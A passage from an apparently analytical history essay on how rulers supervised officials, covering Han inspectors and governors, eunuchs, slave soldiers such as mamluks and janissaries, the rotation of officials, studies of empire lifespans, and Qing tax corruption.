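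Adding another inspector to watch the first does not solve the problem, because he could be dishonest too. The bribe can also be larger than the theft, as the earlier sums on the price of honesty show. If a thief has a 50% chance of losing his office, the ruler can deter a theft of 100 by making the office worth 222 to its holder. An official who steals anyway and is found out stands to lose the future years of that office, worth 200 to him now, so he might pay an inspector up to 200 to keep quiet.

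If the chance of exposure is again 50%, the ruler has to make the inspector's post worth 444 to get him to refuse a bribe of 200. If a second inspector then catches him, he might pay up to 400 for silence. In general, if *b* is the original theft and *p* the chance of dismissal at each level, the largest bribe worth paying is *b*/*p* at the first level of supervision, *b*/*p*² at the second and *b*/*p*³ at the third. With *p* = 0.8, the largest bribe rises much more slowly, from 125 to 156 to 195. Actual bribes were probably smaller, because few officials could raise so much money quickly. But a chain of supervisors clearly works best when each of them is easy to catch, and supervisors far from the capital were hard to catch.

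In 142 the emperor Shundi sent out eight special commissioners to examine the provinces, including their inspectors. The youngest, Zhang Gang, stopped in the capital and buried the wheels of his carriage. He asked why he should bother about foxes when wolves were blocking the road. He then accused Liang Ji, the empress's brother, who held the highest military post. The emperor believed him but left Liang Ji in office.

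The court also threatened to punish supervisors who kept silent about theft. The Chinese Text Project's *xiao huan di ji*, the annals of the emperor Huandi (146–168), includes an edict about senior local officials who had taken 300,000 coins, nearly four years of the cash part of an administrator's salary at the rates of AD 106. The edict made inspectors and administrators guilty of an offence if they failed to report these officials. The threat could work only if the court heard about the theft from someone else.

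Some information came from outside the chain. A new administrator had to report on his predecessor, and was less likely to have shared in the profits of thefts committed before he arrived. Each district also had a respected elder, the "Thrice Venerable", who could write directly to the emperor. De Crespigny mentions several elders who asked the emperor to appoint or keep an official who had served their district well. However, local officials probably had much influence over who became an elder.

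None of this helped if the emperor wanted the money himself. Lingdi, who reigned from 168 to 189, began selling important offices in 178. By the mid-180s he charged every official who took up a new post and put the proceeds in his private treasury. When Sima Zhi became administrator of Julu, the court reduced his payment to three million coins because he was known to be honest. He could raise even that only by squeezing the people he was supposed to protect. The court would not let him resign, and he killed himself on the way to his post.

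### From reports to armies

By then inspectors did much more than inspect. They had originally toured their regions and returned to the capital at the end of each year to report. Under Later Han they lived in permanent provincial headquarters and sent a clerk with the report. Their staff handled accounts, nominations for office and even military equipment.

Something similar happened one level down, where administrators sent investigators to the counties, at first mainly to carry orders. The investigators gradually took on general supervision and then helped to arrange taxation, labour service and recruitment. Giving them more work was natural because they already travelled through the counties and knew them. But an investigator who helped to collect a tax could no longer report on its collection as an outsider.

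Inspectors gained command of troops because the court had limited the other forces that could put down disturbances. No administrator could act outside his own commandery, which prevented neighbours from combining against the emperor but also let bandits escape across the boundary. The professional regiments near the capital had only about 4,200 men, and the inner commanderies no longer gave most men military training. When a disturbance was too big for one commandery, the court therefore let the inspector raise and command troops from across the province. In Jiaozhi, in the south, the inspector could act on his own initiative because the capital was so far away.

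In 184 the Yellow Turbans, a religious movement with followers in many provinces, rose in revolt. The government defeated the main rebel armies within a year, but smaller revolts continued. In 188 the minister Liu Yan proposed replacing inspectors with governors of ministerial rank, who would have full authority over their provinces. He blamed the disorder on corrupt local officials who had bought their posts. He also wanted to escape the capital's dangerous politics. The court appointed three governors, including Liu Yan, whom it sent to Yi, a province centred on modern Sichuan.

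The change greatly increased what a single official could control. An average commandery had about 1 percent of the empire's population. Yi province had almost 15 percent, or 7.2 million people, around AD 140, and mountains separated it from the capital. A governor could use the taxes and soldiers of a dozen commanderies against small rebellions. De Crespigny says the new provincial administrations tended to eliminate these rebellions, but the provinces then often became rivals to the central government.

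Liu Yan did so almost at once. According to the third-century historian Chen Shou, he sent the religious leader Zhang Lu to occupy the valley through which the road to the capital ran. Zhang Lu cut the road and killed the emperor's envoys. Liu Yan then wrote to the court that bandits had blocked the way and he could no longer communicate, an excuse much like the one in Ishbi-Erra's letters. He came from another province and had not sided with the local elite. He executed more than ten leading local men and recruited many of his soldiers from refugees. When he died in 194, his son took over the province and kept it until another warlord drove him out in 214.

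Liu Yu, the governor in the northeast, refused other commanders' offer to make him emperor, and a general nominally under his command killed him in 193. Huang Wan, the third governor, soon returned to a post at court. The governorships made independence easier, but only one of the first three governors kept his province for himself.

Events in the capital did more to start the break-up. In 189 palace eunuchs murdered the regent, and officers loyal to him massacred the eunuchs. Dong Zhuo, a frontier general who had twice refused to give up his troops, then marched into the capital and replaced the young emperor. Inspectors and administrators in the east raised armies against him and were soon fighting one another. Many of them had never been governors. Yuan Shao started as the administrator of one commandery and took over the province of Ji in 191. Its governor, Han Fu, gave way partly because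 he had once served under the Yuan family, which had held the highest offices for four generations and had former subordinates all over the empire.

The warlords kept using the old titles. Yuan Shao appointed his son inspector of a neighbouring province while a rival named someone else to the same post. In 209 Sun Quan and Liu Bei, two rulers in the south, each recommended the other as governor of a province. The dynasty formally ended in 220, when Cao Pi, whose father had controlled the last Han emperor for more than twenty years, took the throne.

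The bureaucracy still deserves some credit, because after 154 BC no administrator or inspector permanently detached a large region while the centre was stable. Breakaways came when the centre failed, first under Wang Mang and again after 189. Gongsun Shu, who declared himself emperor in AD 25 in the region Liu Yan would later hold, had governed only a commandery under Wang Mang, so he did not need a provincial governorship to break away.

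### Why China was reunited

Mann (1977) saw such collapses as part of a dynastic cycle. Expensive wars, overpopulation, incompetent emperors or quarrels in the imperial family lead the government to raise taxes. Peasants revolt, and the emperor has to rely on local strongmen with private armies. Taxation becomes uneven, trade declines and banditry increases. Radical peasant movements attack landlords and officials, but they rarely spread beyond the area where the peasants sell their goods. To expand further, a rebel leader needs the gentry, who have soldiers and know people in other districts. He therefore plays down his radical promises, allies with the gentry and founds a new dynasty much like the old one.

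Gaozu's career partly fits this. He had been a village officer under Qin, whose duties included escorting convicts, and he became an outlaw after many of his prisoners escaped. In 196 BC, as emperor, he invited talented men from across the country to join his government.

The gentry's position in the government also helps explain why China differed from western Rome. Roman senators were exempt from the duties of local office, and emperors who tried to end the exemption failed. Rome's greatest landowners could keep their estates without taking much part in running the state. The Chinese gentry had no assembly of their own, such as a senate, but they filled the bureaucracy. Mann suggests that the imperial bureaucracy may have been the only effective way for landlords in such large societies to organise themselves. When a dynasty fell, the gentry therefore had good reason to help build another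 government with offices for them to fill.

This argument explains why every would-be ruler set up an imperial administration, but it explains less convincingly why China ended up with only one. After 220 there were three rival states, and a landlord's son could have a good career in any of them. Mann also cites the economist Chi Ch'ao-ting on "key economic areas", regional economies that could manage without the rest of the empire in a crisis, though at some cost. These would have made a lasting division easier.

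Mann's article contains little evidence specific to the Han. It treats China from 206 BC to AD 1368 as a single case, which he admits ignores historical changes. His examples include the economic policies of the Song dynasty in the eleventh century and the rebel who founded the Ming in the fourteenth. His remark about how far peasant revolts spread comes from Jean Chesneaux's book on the years 1840 to 1949. He thought the gentry's grip on the bureaucracy became especially strong after Confucian examinations were introduced, but these were a minor route into office under the Han. His account of the government's dependence on landlords fits Later Han well, though the full cycle, with a quick alliance and reunification, fits later dynasties better.

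The Jin dynasty reunited the country in 280. Its founder thought the previous dynasty had fallen because the ruling family had no strong members to defend it, so he gave his own relatives territories and armies, as Gaozu had done. By 291 those relatives were fighting a civil war, and peoples from the northern frontier then conquered the north. Lasting reunification came only in 589. A historian writing in 550 might reasonably have concluded that China had broken up for good, as the western Roman empire had.

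Some northern conquerors rebuilt the tax system, while in the West the Frankish kings let the Roman land tax decay. From 485 the Northern Wei, a dynasty of frontier origin, allotted land to peasant households, registered them and taxed them directly. A Chinese ruler could therefore still pay soldiers and officials out of taxes, and had less need to give them land.

The Sui dynasty, which completed the reunification in 589, changed the arrangement that had left Han administrators dependent on local men. It abolished the commanderies and had a ministry in the capital appoint senior local staff, who now had to come from other areas and change posts every few years. The dynasty fell in 618 after failed wars in Korea, heavy conscription and widespread revolts.

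## Officials chosen because they had no local ties

The Han rule of avoidance kept officials away from their relatives, but they still had families to enrich and homes to retire to. Some rulers wanted men who had neither, so they bought foreign slaves, took boys from conquered villages, or promoted eunuchs, who could not have children. Many of these men served faithfully for their whole careers, but others murdered the rulers who had promoted them, which suggests that local ties were not the only thing that turned officials into rivals.

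### Four conditions of going native

The phrase "going native" conflates four conditions. An official may have a local interest, such as an estate in the province or a wife from one of its families. He may have an independent resource, meaning revenue, food or soldiers he can use without the ruler's consent. He may go unobserved for long enough to take something. And he may have an heir, or another successor he cares about, who will enjoy what he keeps.

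An official who goes native has a local interest by definition, but an official may be able to become autonomous without one. Ishbi-Erra kept Isin although he was probably an outsider there, but one uncertain case isn't enough to show this. Several later rulers came closer to testing it, because they deliberately chose officials who lacked local interests, heirs or both.

Officials without local ties still depended on people with interests of their own, as Han administrators had depended on their local staff. Duindam (2018) describes in *Rulers and Elites in Global History* how local elites in later states supplied the knowledge that agents from the centre needed, while advancing their own interests at court.

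### Assyrian governors without heirs

The kings of Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, used eunuchs to run much of their empire. *Heads and Beds* (Frazer 2022) cites an argument that a thirteenth-century BC king was already promoting them to key posts. Scholars have debated, however, whether their title, *ša rēši*, always meant a castrated man. By the seventh century Assyria had about seventy provinces. According to *The Trials of Esarhaddon. The Conspiracy of 670 BC*, governorships were not hereditary, and kings preferred eunuchs because eunuchs had no dynasty to scheme for. Some of the highest officials came from the royal clan or old noble families, but the Assyriologist Karen Radner notes that many were eunuchs of "deliberately obscure origins".

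A king who appointed a governor with no local ties got his province back when the governor died, because the governor had no son there who already knew the treasurer and the garrison.

Eunuchs still gained a good deal of autonomy between 823 and 745 BC, when most kings were weak. *How To (Not) Be King* (Zaia 2018) examines inscriptions that high officials put up in the style of kings, some describing the officials' own campaigns and buildings. Twenty-four survive, compared with only 35 from the kings of the same period. Five of the ten officials who put them up were eunuchs, and those five produced 13 of the 24 texts.

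The Assyrian governor Nergal-eresh ruled a large area west of the Tigris and took credit in a stone inscription for founding 331 settlements there in the king's name. Someone later chiselled off his part of the text. A palace herald called Bel-Harran-belu-usur founded a city, named it after himself and exempted it from taxes on grain and straw. His monument shows him without a beard, as Assyrian sculptors usually showed eunuchs. He presumably had no son to inherit the city, but it would still have carried his name.

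Historians disagree about whether these men usurped the king's authority or whether they and the king deliberately shared it to hold the empire together. Zaia finds that they carefully avoided royal titles and never claimed that a god had chosen them to rule. On either view, they controlled a great deal of land and revenue even though they had no sons.

Having no children removes some of an official's reason to steal, though perhaps less than the kings hoped. Suppose an estate yields 10 talents a year and its holder has a discount factor of 0.9. The estate is worth 100 talents to him if his family can keep it forever, and 88 if he has 20 years to live and no heir. Heirs matter much more to a more patient man, since with a discount factor of 0.97 the two figures are 333 and 152. Childlessness probably does more to limit the damage, because nobody has an obvious claim to the estate after the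 official dies.

Tiglath-pileser III, who took power in about 745 BC, divided the largest provinces and relied heavily on eunuchs to govern them. As far as we know, no governor broke a province away from the empire for long during the next hundred years. A king's brother, who ruled Babylon, led the most dangerous revolt of that time.

The palace was less secure. Groß and Kertai describe three gates of control, each with its own staff, between the Assyrian king and anyone who wanted to see him. In 670 BC King Esarhaddon executed many of his magnates after learning of a conspiracy. Mattila's *The Chief Singer and Other Late Eponyms* shows that palace officials such as the chief cook and the chamberlain first had years named after them in the empire's last decades, an honour they had not held before. In the 620s the chief eunuch Sin-shumu-lishir, who had helped a young king to the throne, briefly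 claimed it for himself, even though he could not found a dynasty.

### The Turkish guards of the caliphs

The Abbasid caliphs ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, where their soldiers belonged to factions with supporters in Baghdad. Al-Mutasim, caliph from 833 to 842, built a new army around Turks from Central Asia, many of whom he had bought as slaves. In 836 he moved with them to a new capital at Samarra, about 80 miles north of Baghdad. According to the geographer al-Yaqubi, he housed them apart from the townspeople, bought slave women for them to marry and forbade them to marry anyone else, so they could have children without gaining in-laws in Iraq.

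The caliph gained excellent mounted archers who owed nothing to the old factions, but the arrangement worked for less than thirty years. By 861 leading Turks had estates of their own. The caliph al-Mutawakkil wanted to weaken them and ordered the general Wasif's estates confiscated. That December a group of Turkish guards killed al-Mutawakkil in his palace, probably with the knowledge of his eldest son. Soldiers brought down three of the four caliphs who reigned in the next nine years, and none of the three lived long afterwards.

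Turkish officers with no local ties did not keep the provinces obedient to the Abbasid caliphs. In 868 Ahmad ibn Tulun, the son of a Turkish slave soldier, went to Egypt as deputy for its absentee governor. He had grown up in Samarra and had no family in Egypt. Within a few years he had removed the finance director, who answered to the caliph, and was using Egypt's revenue to pay a large army of his own. He left the province to his son, and the caliphs recovered it only in 905.

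### The mamluks of Egypt

*Mamluk*, Arabic for "owned", became the usual word for a slave soldier. Al-Salih, sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, built a mamluk corps larger than any before it. Johnston explains in a popular history, *The Mamluk Revolution, 1250*, that slavers were then bringing many Turkish boys from the Black Sea and that buyers typically chose boys between 8 and 10. The boys forgot their home languages and learned to think of themselves as mamluks.

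Al-Salih died in 1249, during a French invasion. The mamluks he had bought helped to defeat the French, but his heir, Turanshah, arrived with his own followers and began to give them the best posts. In May 1250 the mamluks killed Turanshah, after serving the dynasty for about ten years. They soon made one of their own officers sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

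The new rulers kept the system that had produced them, importing boys and mostly keeping their own sons out of the highest commands. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes describes how they controlled most of Egypt's arable land as a group and distributed it in temporary grants that the state could revoke.

But over time, much of the land passed into religious endowments and came under more private control. A mamluk who founded an endowment could make his descendants its managers and pay them from its income, so his family could keep some of his wealth even if his sons had no army career. Sultans also tried to leave the throne to their sons, with mixed results. Between 1341 and 1382, twelve descendants of one sultan reigned in turn, but senior officers made the decisions for most of them.

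### Slave soldiers and the length of reigns

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century. After that, Christian kings reigned longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap grew.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how rulers raised armies. A European king relied on feudal lords, who could demand limits on his power in return. A sultan with slave soldiers had less need of local notables, so they had little to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney argue that the limits on European kings made politics more stable. They suggest the difference in bargaining power may be why the Glorious Revolution, which strengthened Parliament against the crown in 1688–89, happened in England and not in Egypt.

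The murders of 861 and 1250 fit this argument, but comparing two regions cannot isolate the effect of slave soldiers. The gap could have widened because European kings became safer, even if sultans were no less safe than before. European kings also increasingly left the crown to their eldest sons, which gave younger brothers less of a claim to fight for. And a long reign does not show that a ruler's governors obeyed him. Philip I of France reigned for 48 years, until 1108, with little control beyond the region around Paris.

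### Ottoman recruits and their families

From about the late fourteenth century, the Ottoman sultans sent officers to Christian villages in their own empire, mostly in the Balkans, to take boys, who were then converted to Islam and taught Turkish. The ablest went to palace schools and could become governors or even grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister. Many of the others joined the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. When a senior official died or fell from favour, the sultan could confiscate his fortune.

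Taking recruits away from their homes gave the Ottoman sultans capable officials without noble families behind them for about two centuries, but the recruits' separation from home was never complete. Sokollu Mehmed, a recruit from Bosnia who was grand vizier from 1565 to 1579, found posts for his relatives. When the Ottomans restored the Serbian patriarchate in 1557, a close relative of his became its first head, probably with his help.

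At first, janissaries were not supposed to marry while on active service. During the sixteenth century the sultans relaxed this rule, and janissaries' sons began to join the corps. Inflation reduced the value of janissaries' pay, so many took up trades in Istanbul. The corps also grew, from under 13,000 men in 1567 to more than 37,000 in 1609. By then the janissaries had local ties in the capital, including families and shops to protect.

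In 1622 a rumour spread that Sultan Osman II planned to raise a new army in the provinces to replace the janissaries. They revolted, and Osman was deposed and then killed. The corps survived until Mahmud II destroyed it in 1826. The historian Baki Tezcan argues that revolts like this one limited the sultans' power. If he is right, some people in Istanbul may have gained from what the sultans saw as a loss of control.

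### How Tang eunuchs came to command an army

The Tang emperors of China (618–907) gave eunuchs military power because a general had nearly destroyed the dynasty. That general, An Lushan, held three frontier commands when he rebelled in 755, and the war lasted eight years. Eunuchs had usually run the palace and carried messages, but emperors now relied on them more to live alongside the generals and report on them. In 783 mutinous troops drove the emperor Dezong from his capital, and his generals failed to protect him. After his return he gave eunuchs command of the Divine Strategy Army, the main force near the capital, and in 796 he made the arrangement permanent.

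The Tang emperor Dezong had good reason to give eunuchs command of the palace army, and at first it worked. With this army, his grandson Xianzong regained control of several provinces whose governors had stopped obeying the court. But Xianzong died in 820, probably killed by a eunuch, and eunuchs put seven of the next eight emperors on the throne.

In 835 the emperor Wenzong and a few ministers tried to get rid of the eunuchs. An official announced that sweet dew, a lucky sign, had fallen on a tree in a courtyard where the plotters had hidden soldiers. The eunuchs went to look, but the wind lifted a curtain and they saw the armed men. They ran back, seized the emperor and sent their troops to kill more than a thousand people. Wenzong kept his title until he died in 840. He is said to have complained that the last Han emperor had been in the power of great lords, while he was in the power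 of his own household slaves.

His situation is a clear example of capture at the centre, in which a ruler keeps his formal authority but the people who guard him or handle his information control his decisions. The eunuchs kept this power until 903, when they were massacred by a warlord who took the throne four years later.

An edict of 791 also let senior eunuchs adopt one son each as an heir, and some adoptive families held high posts for several generations.

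### Which of the conditions mattered

These groups lacked different things when they took power:

| Agents | Local interest | Independent resource | Free from observation | Heirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assyrian eunuchs, about 800 BC | Probably few ties at first | Provincial revenue | Largely | None of their own |
| Turkish guards, 861 | Estates, but no local in-laws | Arms and estates | No | Yes |
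| Egyptian mamluks, 1250 | Very little | Arms | No | Few |
| Janissaries, 1622 | Families and trades in the capital | Arms and trades | No | Yes |
| Tang eunuchs, 835 | In the palace only | An army | No | Adopted sons |

Every group in the table had an independent resource, and this is the only condition listed that looks necessary. Being unobserved helped a governor hide revenue, but the guards who killed the caliph did so in his own palace. Having heirs gave men more reason to accumulate property, but the Assyrian eunuchs accumulated it without heirs. Because the table includes only groups that gained power, it cannot show how often men with an independent resource stayed loyal.

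Many of these officials did stay loyal. Narses, a eunuch, led the army that completed the reconquest of Italy for the emperor Justinian in the 550s, and then governed Italy for more than a decade. He had soldiers and revenue far from Constantinople but never tried to rule Italy independently.

An agent with nowhere else to go was both easier to discipline and more dangerous. Suppose two officers each receive 200 talents a year. One owns an estate that would bring him 150 a year if he went home, and the other, a slave soldier, has nothing. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, dismissal would cost the first man 500 talents in discounted future income and the second 2,000. The slave soldier therefore has four times as much reason to avoid offending the ruler, but also four times as much reason to prevent his dismissal if he expects it anyway. The crises of 861, 1250 and 1622 all began when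 soldiers thought a ruler was about to take away their property or give their positions to others.

Rulers who cut their agents' local ties seem to have had less trouble in the provinces and more in the palace, as in Assyria after 745 BC and Tang China under Xianzong. But these rulers usually kept their slaves and eunuchs close and armed them, so proximity may have mattered more than the lack of ties. One can test this by looking at outsiders whom rulers sent far away and at guards with roots nearby.

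The Ottoman province of Algiers is the best example of outsiders serving far from the capital. Its garrison recruited most of its men in Anatolia, over a thousand miles away, and largely kept soldiers' sons by local women out of high office. The soldiers still took control of the government from the sultan's governor in 1659, and in 1711 their leader turned away the new governor the sultan had sent. They had remained outsiders, but they controlled the province's taxes and much of the profit from its pirates.

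The Roman emperors' Praetorian Guard recruited mainly in Italy during its first two centuries. In 193 its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Liang Ji, who dominated the Han court in the 140s and 150s, was an empress's brother from a great family.

An agent's position therefore seems to explain more than his origins do. Armed men near the ruler could capture him whether they were foreign slaves or well-connected natives, and distant soldiers could keep a province without marrying into local families. Cutting local ties helped a ruler take back offices and land when an official died, as long as the official had no way to provide for a successor. But within a few generations, mamluks had family endowments and janissaries were enrolling their sons.

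### The costs of moving officials around

No ruler could staff a whole empire with eunuchs and slaves. It was easier to move ordinary officials before they formed local ties, but this gave them little reason to care what happened in a place after they left.

A rotated official faces the same choice as the tax-farmer who could gain 30 talents by seizing seed grain and oxen, but would lose 10 in every later year. He seizes them if he expects to stay three more years, because he values the later losses at about 24 talents, but not if he expects to stay four, when he values them at about 31. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, an article on how long ancient rulers lasted, distinguishes "roving" bandits, who have short time horizons, from "stationary" bandits, who have long ones. Frequent rotation can make even a properly appointed, salaried governor act like a roving bandit.

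The Roman emperor Tiberius apparently thought that replacing governors often made extortion worse. According to the historian Josephus, he left them in office for many years and explained why with a story about a wounded man covered in flies. A passer-by offers to brush the flies off, but the man refuses, because these are already full and the next ones would arrive hungry. Tiberius sent only two governors to Judaea in 22 years.

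The Mughal emperors of India gave officers the right to collect the taxes of particular districts and usually moved them every three or four years. François Bernier, a French physician who lived there in the 1660s, reported that officers saw no point in improving land they might lose at any moment. Some historians have treated this neglect as a major cause of the empire's decline. Others have found districts where farming and revenue kept growing despite the transfers, so Bernier may have described the worst cases.

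In the seventeenth-century Ottoman Empire, many governors paid heavily for their appointments and held a province for only a year or two. A governor who had borrowed the money had to collect enough to repay it with interest before he made any profit, and he had little time to learn who could pay. Governors increasingly relied on local notables as deputies and tax collectors, and by the eighteenth century some of these notables had private armies.

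## How well the evidence supports the explanation

Mann claims that agrarian empires went through a cycle in which rulers gained control and then lost it, and that rulers lost it because they could not supervise their officials. These two claims need separate evidence. Droughts or invasions could have caused a cycle even if every governor had been honest, and officials could have stolen for centuries without bringing down an empire.

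### Do empires weaken with age?

If officials gradually took the state's resources for themselves, old empires should have been easier to destroy than young ones. Several researchers have tested this by comparing how long many empires lasted.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that empires did not become more likely to end as they grew older. It used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had collected for 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under that distribution, an empire would have about a 37 percent chance of ending within the next century, whether it was 10 years old or 500.

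Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, got a similar result from 168 empires, some of them modern. If empires aged as people do, most would end at fairly similar ages, and the standard deviation of their lifespans would be well below the mean. In his data the mean is 298 years and the standard deviation is 310. The median is 210 years, almost exactly what an exponential distribution predicts. He tested the full set of lifespans against that distribution and could not reject it (p = 0.71), though he points out that this does not prove it is right. Estimating the distribution's mean from the same data made rejection a little less likely, but a stricter test would probably not have rejected it either.

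Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which covers 324 premodern states over five millennia. They used survival analysis to estimate the risk of a state ending at each age, given that it had lasted that long. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. An article on the website Resilience quotes the researchers as finding the same pattern in both databases they used. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, also finds ageing in civilizations that existed between 3000 BC and AD 1000. He describes most of them as surviving to a good age and then ending within a fairly short period.

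Scheffer's result seems somewhat more informative than Arbesman's or Ciliberti's, because he had the most cases and looked directly at how the risk changed with age. A test of a distribution's overall shape can easily miss a moderate rise in risk.

Even a constant risk across all empires would not rule out ageing. Imagine 100 fragile empires and 100 sturdy ones. In the first century a fragile empire has a 50 percent chance of ending and a sturdy one 10 percent, and both risks then rise by a fifth each century:

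| Century | Fragile empires that end | Sturdy empires that end | Share of all remaining empires that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30% |
| Second | 30 of 50 | 11 of 90 | 29% |
| Third | 14 of 20 | 11 of 79 | 26% |

Every empire in the table becomes weaker with age, but the overall risk of collapse falls because the fragile ones disappear early. This could also explain why Scheffer's curve levels off after two hundred years.

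The rise in Scheffer's curve may be partly an illusion. Historians are less likely to have heard of a state that fell apart after five years than of one that lasted fifty, so very young states may look safer than they were.

Measured lifespans also depend on what counts as the end of an empire. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are a single state that lasted over a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate empire. Zenobia's Palmyra is also a separate empire, one that lasted only a few years, so Rome's loss of its eastern provinces in the 260s and 270s is recorded as Palmyra's early end. Mann's theory is about how much control a ruler had while his empire existed, and lifespans are only an indirect measure of that.

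### Did empires shrink before they fell?

Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by counting the modern countries that lay at least partly inside it. The average empire began at two-thirds of its maximum size, grew for about 80 percent of its life, and then shrank a little.

Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and stayed at that size until they ended. Only the longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first. Ciliberti infers that large empires usually collapsed because of a rare outside event, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis.

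This is a weak argument against Mann. Ciliberti's equation has terms for neighbouring states and outside shocks but none for officials, so it could hardly have been used to detect their effect. And a governor who kept his province's taxes did not change the empire's borders on the map. In 195, for example, most of China was still nominally under the Han emperor, though warlords held nearly all of it.

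*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of fourteen empires and attributes the limits on their growth to accumulating administrative, fiscal and logistical burdens. But the curve can't show whether an empire lost land because of administrative burdens or for some other reason. Four of the fourteen empires (Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, Napoleonic France and the Italian Empire) lost most of their territory to enemy armies.

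### Distance and taxes in Qing China

The best figures on supervision come from the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911 and left detailed tax records. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), the draft of an article he published in 2014, Sng argues that the Qing emperors taxed lightly because they could not stop their officials from extorting money.

About 1,500 county magistrates collected the land taxes, which made up more than 80 percent of the state's revenue. The court in Beijing gave each county a quota but did not know what each household owed. A magistrate could add a small amount to every bill, or demand payment in copper coins at an exchange rate he set. If he delivered the full quota on time and left influential families alone, the court was unlikely to find out.

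In Sng's model, peasants revolt if the emperor and his officials together take more than a certain share of their income. If the limit is 20 percent and officials extort 5 percent, the emperor can safely take 15. In a distant province where officials extort 12 percent, he can take only 8. He should also post fewer officials there, since they bring in less revenue.

Economic growth can make the problem worse. When a magistrate's district becomes richer, each extra percent he extorts brings him more money, but the punishment he risks stays the same. He therefore extorts a larger share, and the emperor has to lower the tax rate. With invented figures and the same limit of 20 percent:

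| Income of the district | Share officials extort | Tax rate the emperor can set | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 15% | 15 |
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 300 | 15% | 5% | 15 |

An empire's growth helps its treasury up to a point and then hurts it. The less the emperor can see of what his officials do, the earlier that point comes.

Sng tested the predictions about distance with figures for 1820. The farther a prefecture was from Beijing, the less land tax its inhabitants officially owed per head and the fewer counties it had for its area. This held after he allowed for population density. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, the capitals of earlier dynasties, had no comparable effect on the number of counties, so the pattern was probably not just inherited from those dynasties.

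He also reconstructed the dynasty's revenue. In 1685 it would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population at a basic standard. That share fell to 5.4 percent in 1753 and 2.3 percent in 1848, though the population had roughly tripled since 1650 and the economy had grown with it. He cites an estimate that the average magistrate in the early nineteenth century made about 30,000 taels of silver a year on the side. A magistrate's salary and official supplement together came to less than 2,400. For 1,500 magistrates, the side income adds up to 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury in silver.

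According to Sng, even a conscientious emperor might have tolerated corruption, because investigators made mistakes and harsher punishments would also have fallen on honest magistrates and driven some of them out of the service. Between 1736 and 1795 the court impeached more than 400 officials for corruption but prosecuted very few.

Nobody has measured how much officials extorted at different distances from Beijing, and this is the main gap in the evidence. Sng infers high extortion from low official taxes in distant places. But emperors may also have taxed the far south lightly because it was harder to hold, or because shipping its grain to the capital cost more. The land tax was a fixed sum that hardly changed for generations, so the pattern of 1820 may largely reflect decisions by much earlier officials. Inflation and population growth would also have reduced the tax burden per person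 without any change in corruption. Sng replies that the emperors could have raised the tax and had good reasons not to. The previous dynasty had raised it three times in its last decades. The average burden was still modest, but the increases fell mostly on the poor, who rebelled.

A comparison with Japan supports Sng's emphasis on size. Sng and Moriguchi find that Qing China taxed less and provided fewer local public goods per person than Tokugawa Japan. Japan's revenue kept pace with its population, while China's shrank after 1750. However, hereditary lords governed most of Japan and taxed their own domains, so Japan's higher taxes may owe as much to who collected them as to the country's size. Sng also cites a study of 127 former colonies that found weaker rule of law in larger countries and in those whose capital is far from the centre.

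Qing China also shows that a ruler can supervise his officials poorly without losing his provinces. Former Qing administrators led a major revolt in the southwest that the court put down in the 1680s. For more than 150 years after that, magistrates and governors enriched themselves but still left office when the emperor dismissed them. The court lost power over the provinces only in the 1850s, when the Taiping Rebellion forced it to let provincial authorities make decisions previously reserved for the emperor. It never fully recovered that power. If Sng is right, corruption contributed to this indirectly, by leaving the government too poor to prevent or quickly defeat a rebellion. Mann describes a more direct route to local autonomy.

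### Why a ruler might not want better records

Sng treats poor supervision as a misfortune for the emperor, but Ma and Rubin (2018) argue in *The Paradox of Power* that he could also have chosen it.

Their argument starts from an absolute ruler's power to confiscate anything he can find. An official who is paid 1,000 taels knows that the ruler may take the money back in the next crisis. If he thinks there is an even chance of this, 500 taels hidden from the ruler are worth as much to him. The ruler can therefore hire him more cheaply by paying a low salary, asking for little revenue and letting him collect extra taxes in secret.

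This arrangement works only while the ruler cannot see the secret income. If he built a good auditing service, officials would expect him to use it against them and would demand much higher salaries, which they would still not trust him to pay. Keeping poor records thus lets him make a credible promise. The premium in the earlier model of an honest official could fail for the same reason. Myerson's solution was an institution that holds the ruler to his promises, but Ma and Rubin reply that an autocrat may have too much to lose from creating one.

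Ma and Rubin support their theory with a pattern that the scholar Huang Zongxi noticed in the seventeenth century. Chinese governments repeatedly abolished the unofficial fees that tax collectors charged and added the amount to the official tax. Each time, officials soon charged new fees on top of the higher tax. In the 1720s, the Qing emperor Yongzheng tried something similar by legalising a surcharge averaging about 12 percent to pay for local government, but unofficial fees later returned. Their return fits Ma and Rubin's theory, but Sng has a simpler explanation, that prices rose and the legal surcharge no longer covered magistrates' costs.

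It is hard to know whether emperors made this choice deliberately, since few would have written down that they preferred bad accounts. Ma and Rubin's theory can explain why constitutional governments in Europe invested more in administration and collected more tax, but so might those governments' need to pay for more frequent wars. Their theory does differ from Sng's in one prediction. If distance was the whole problem, as in Sng's theory, a ruler should have welcomed any cheap way of watching his officials, but a ruler whom nobody trusted might have left it unused.

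### Drought, invasion, population and elite rivalry

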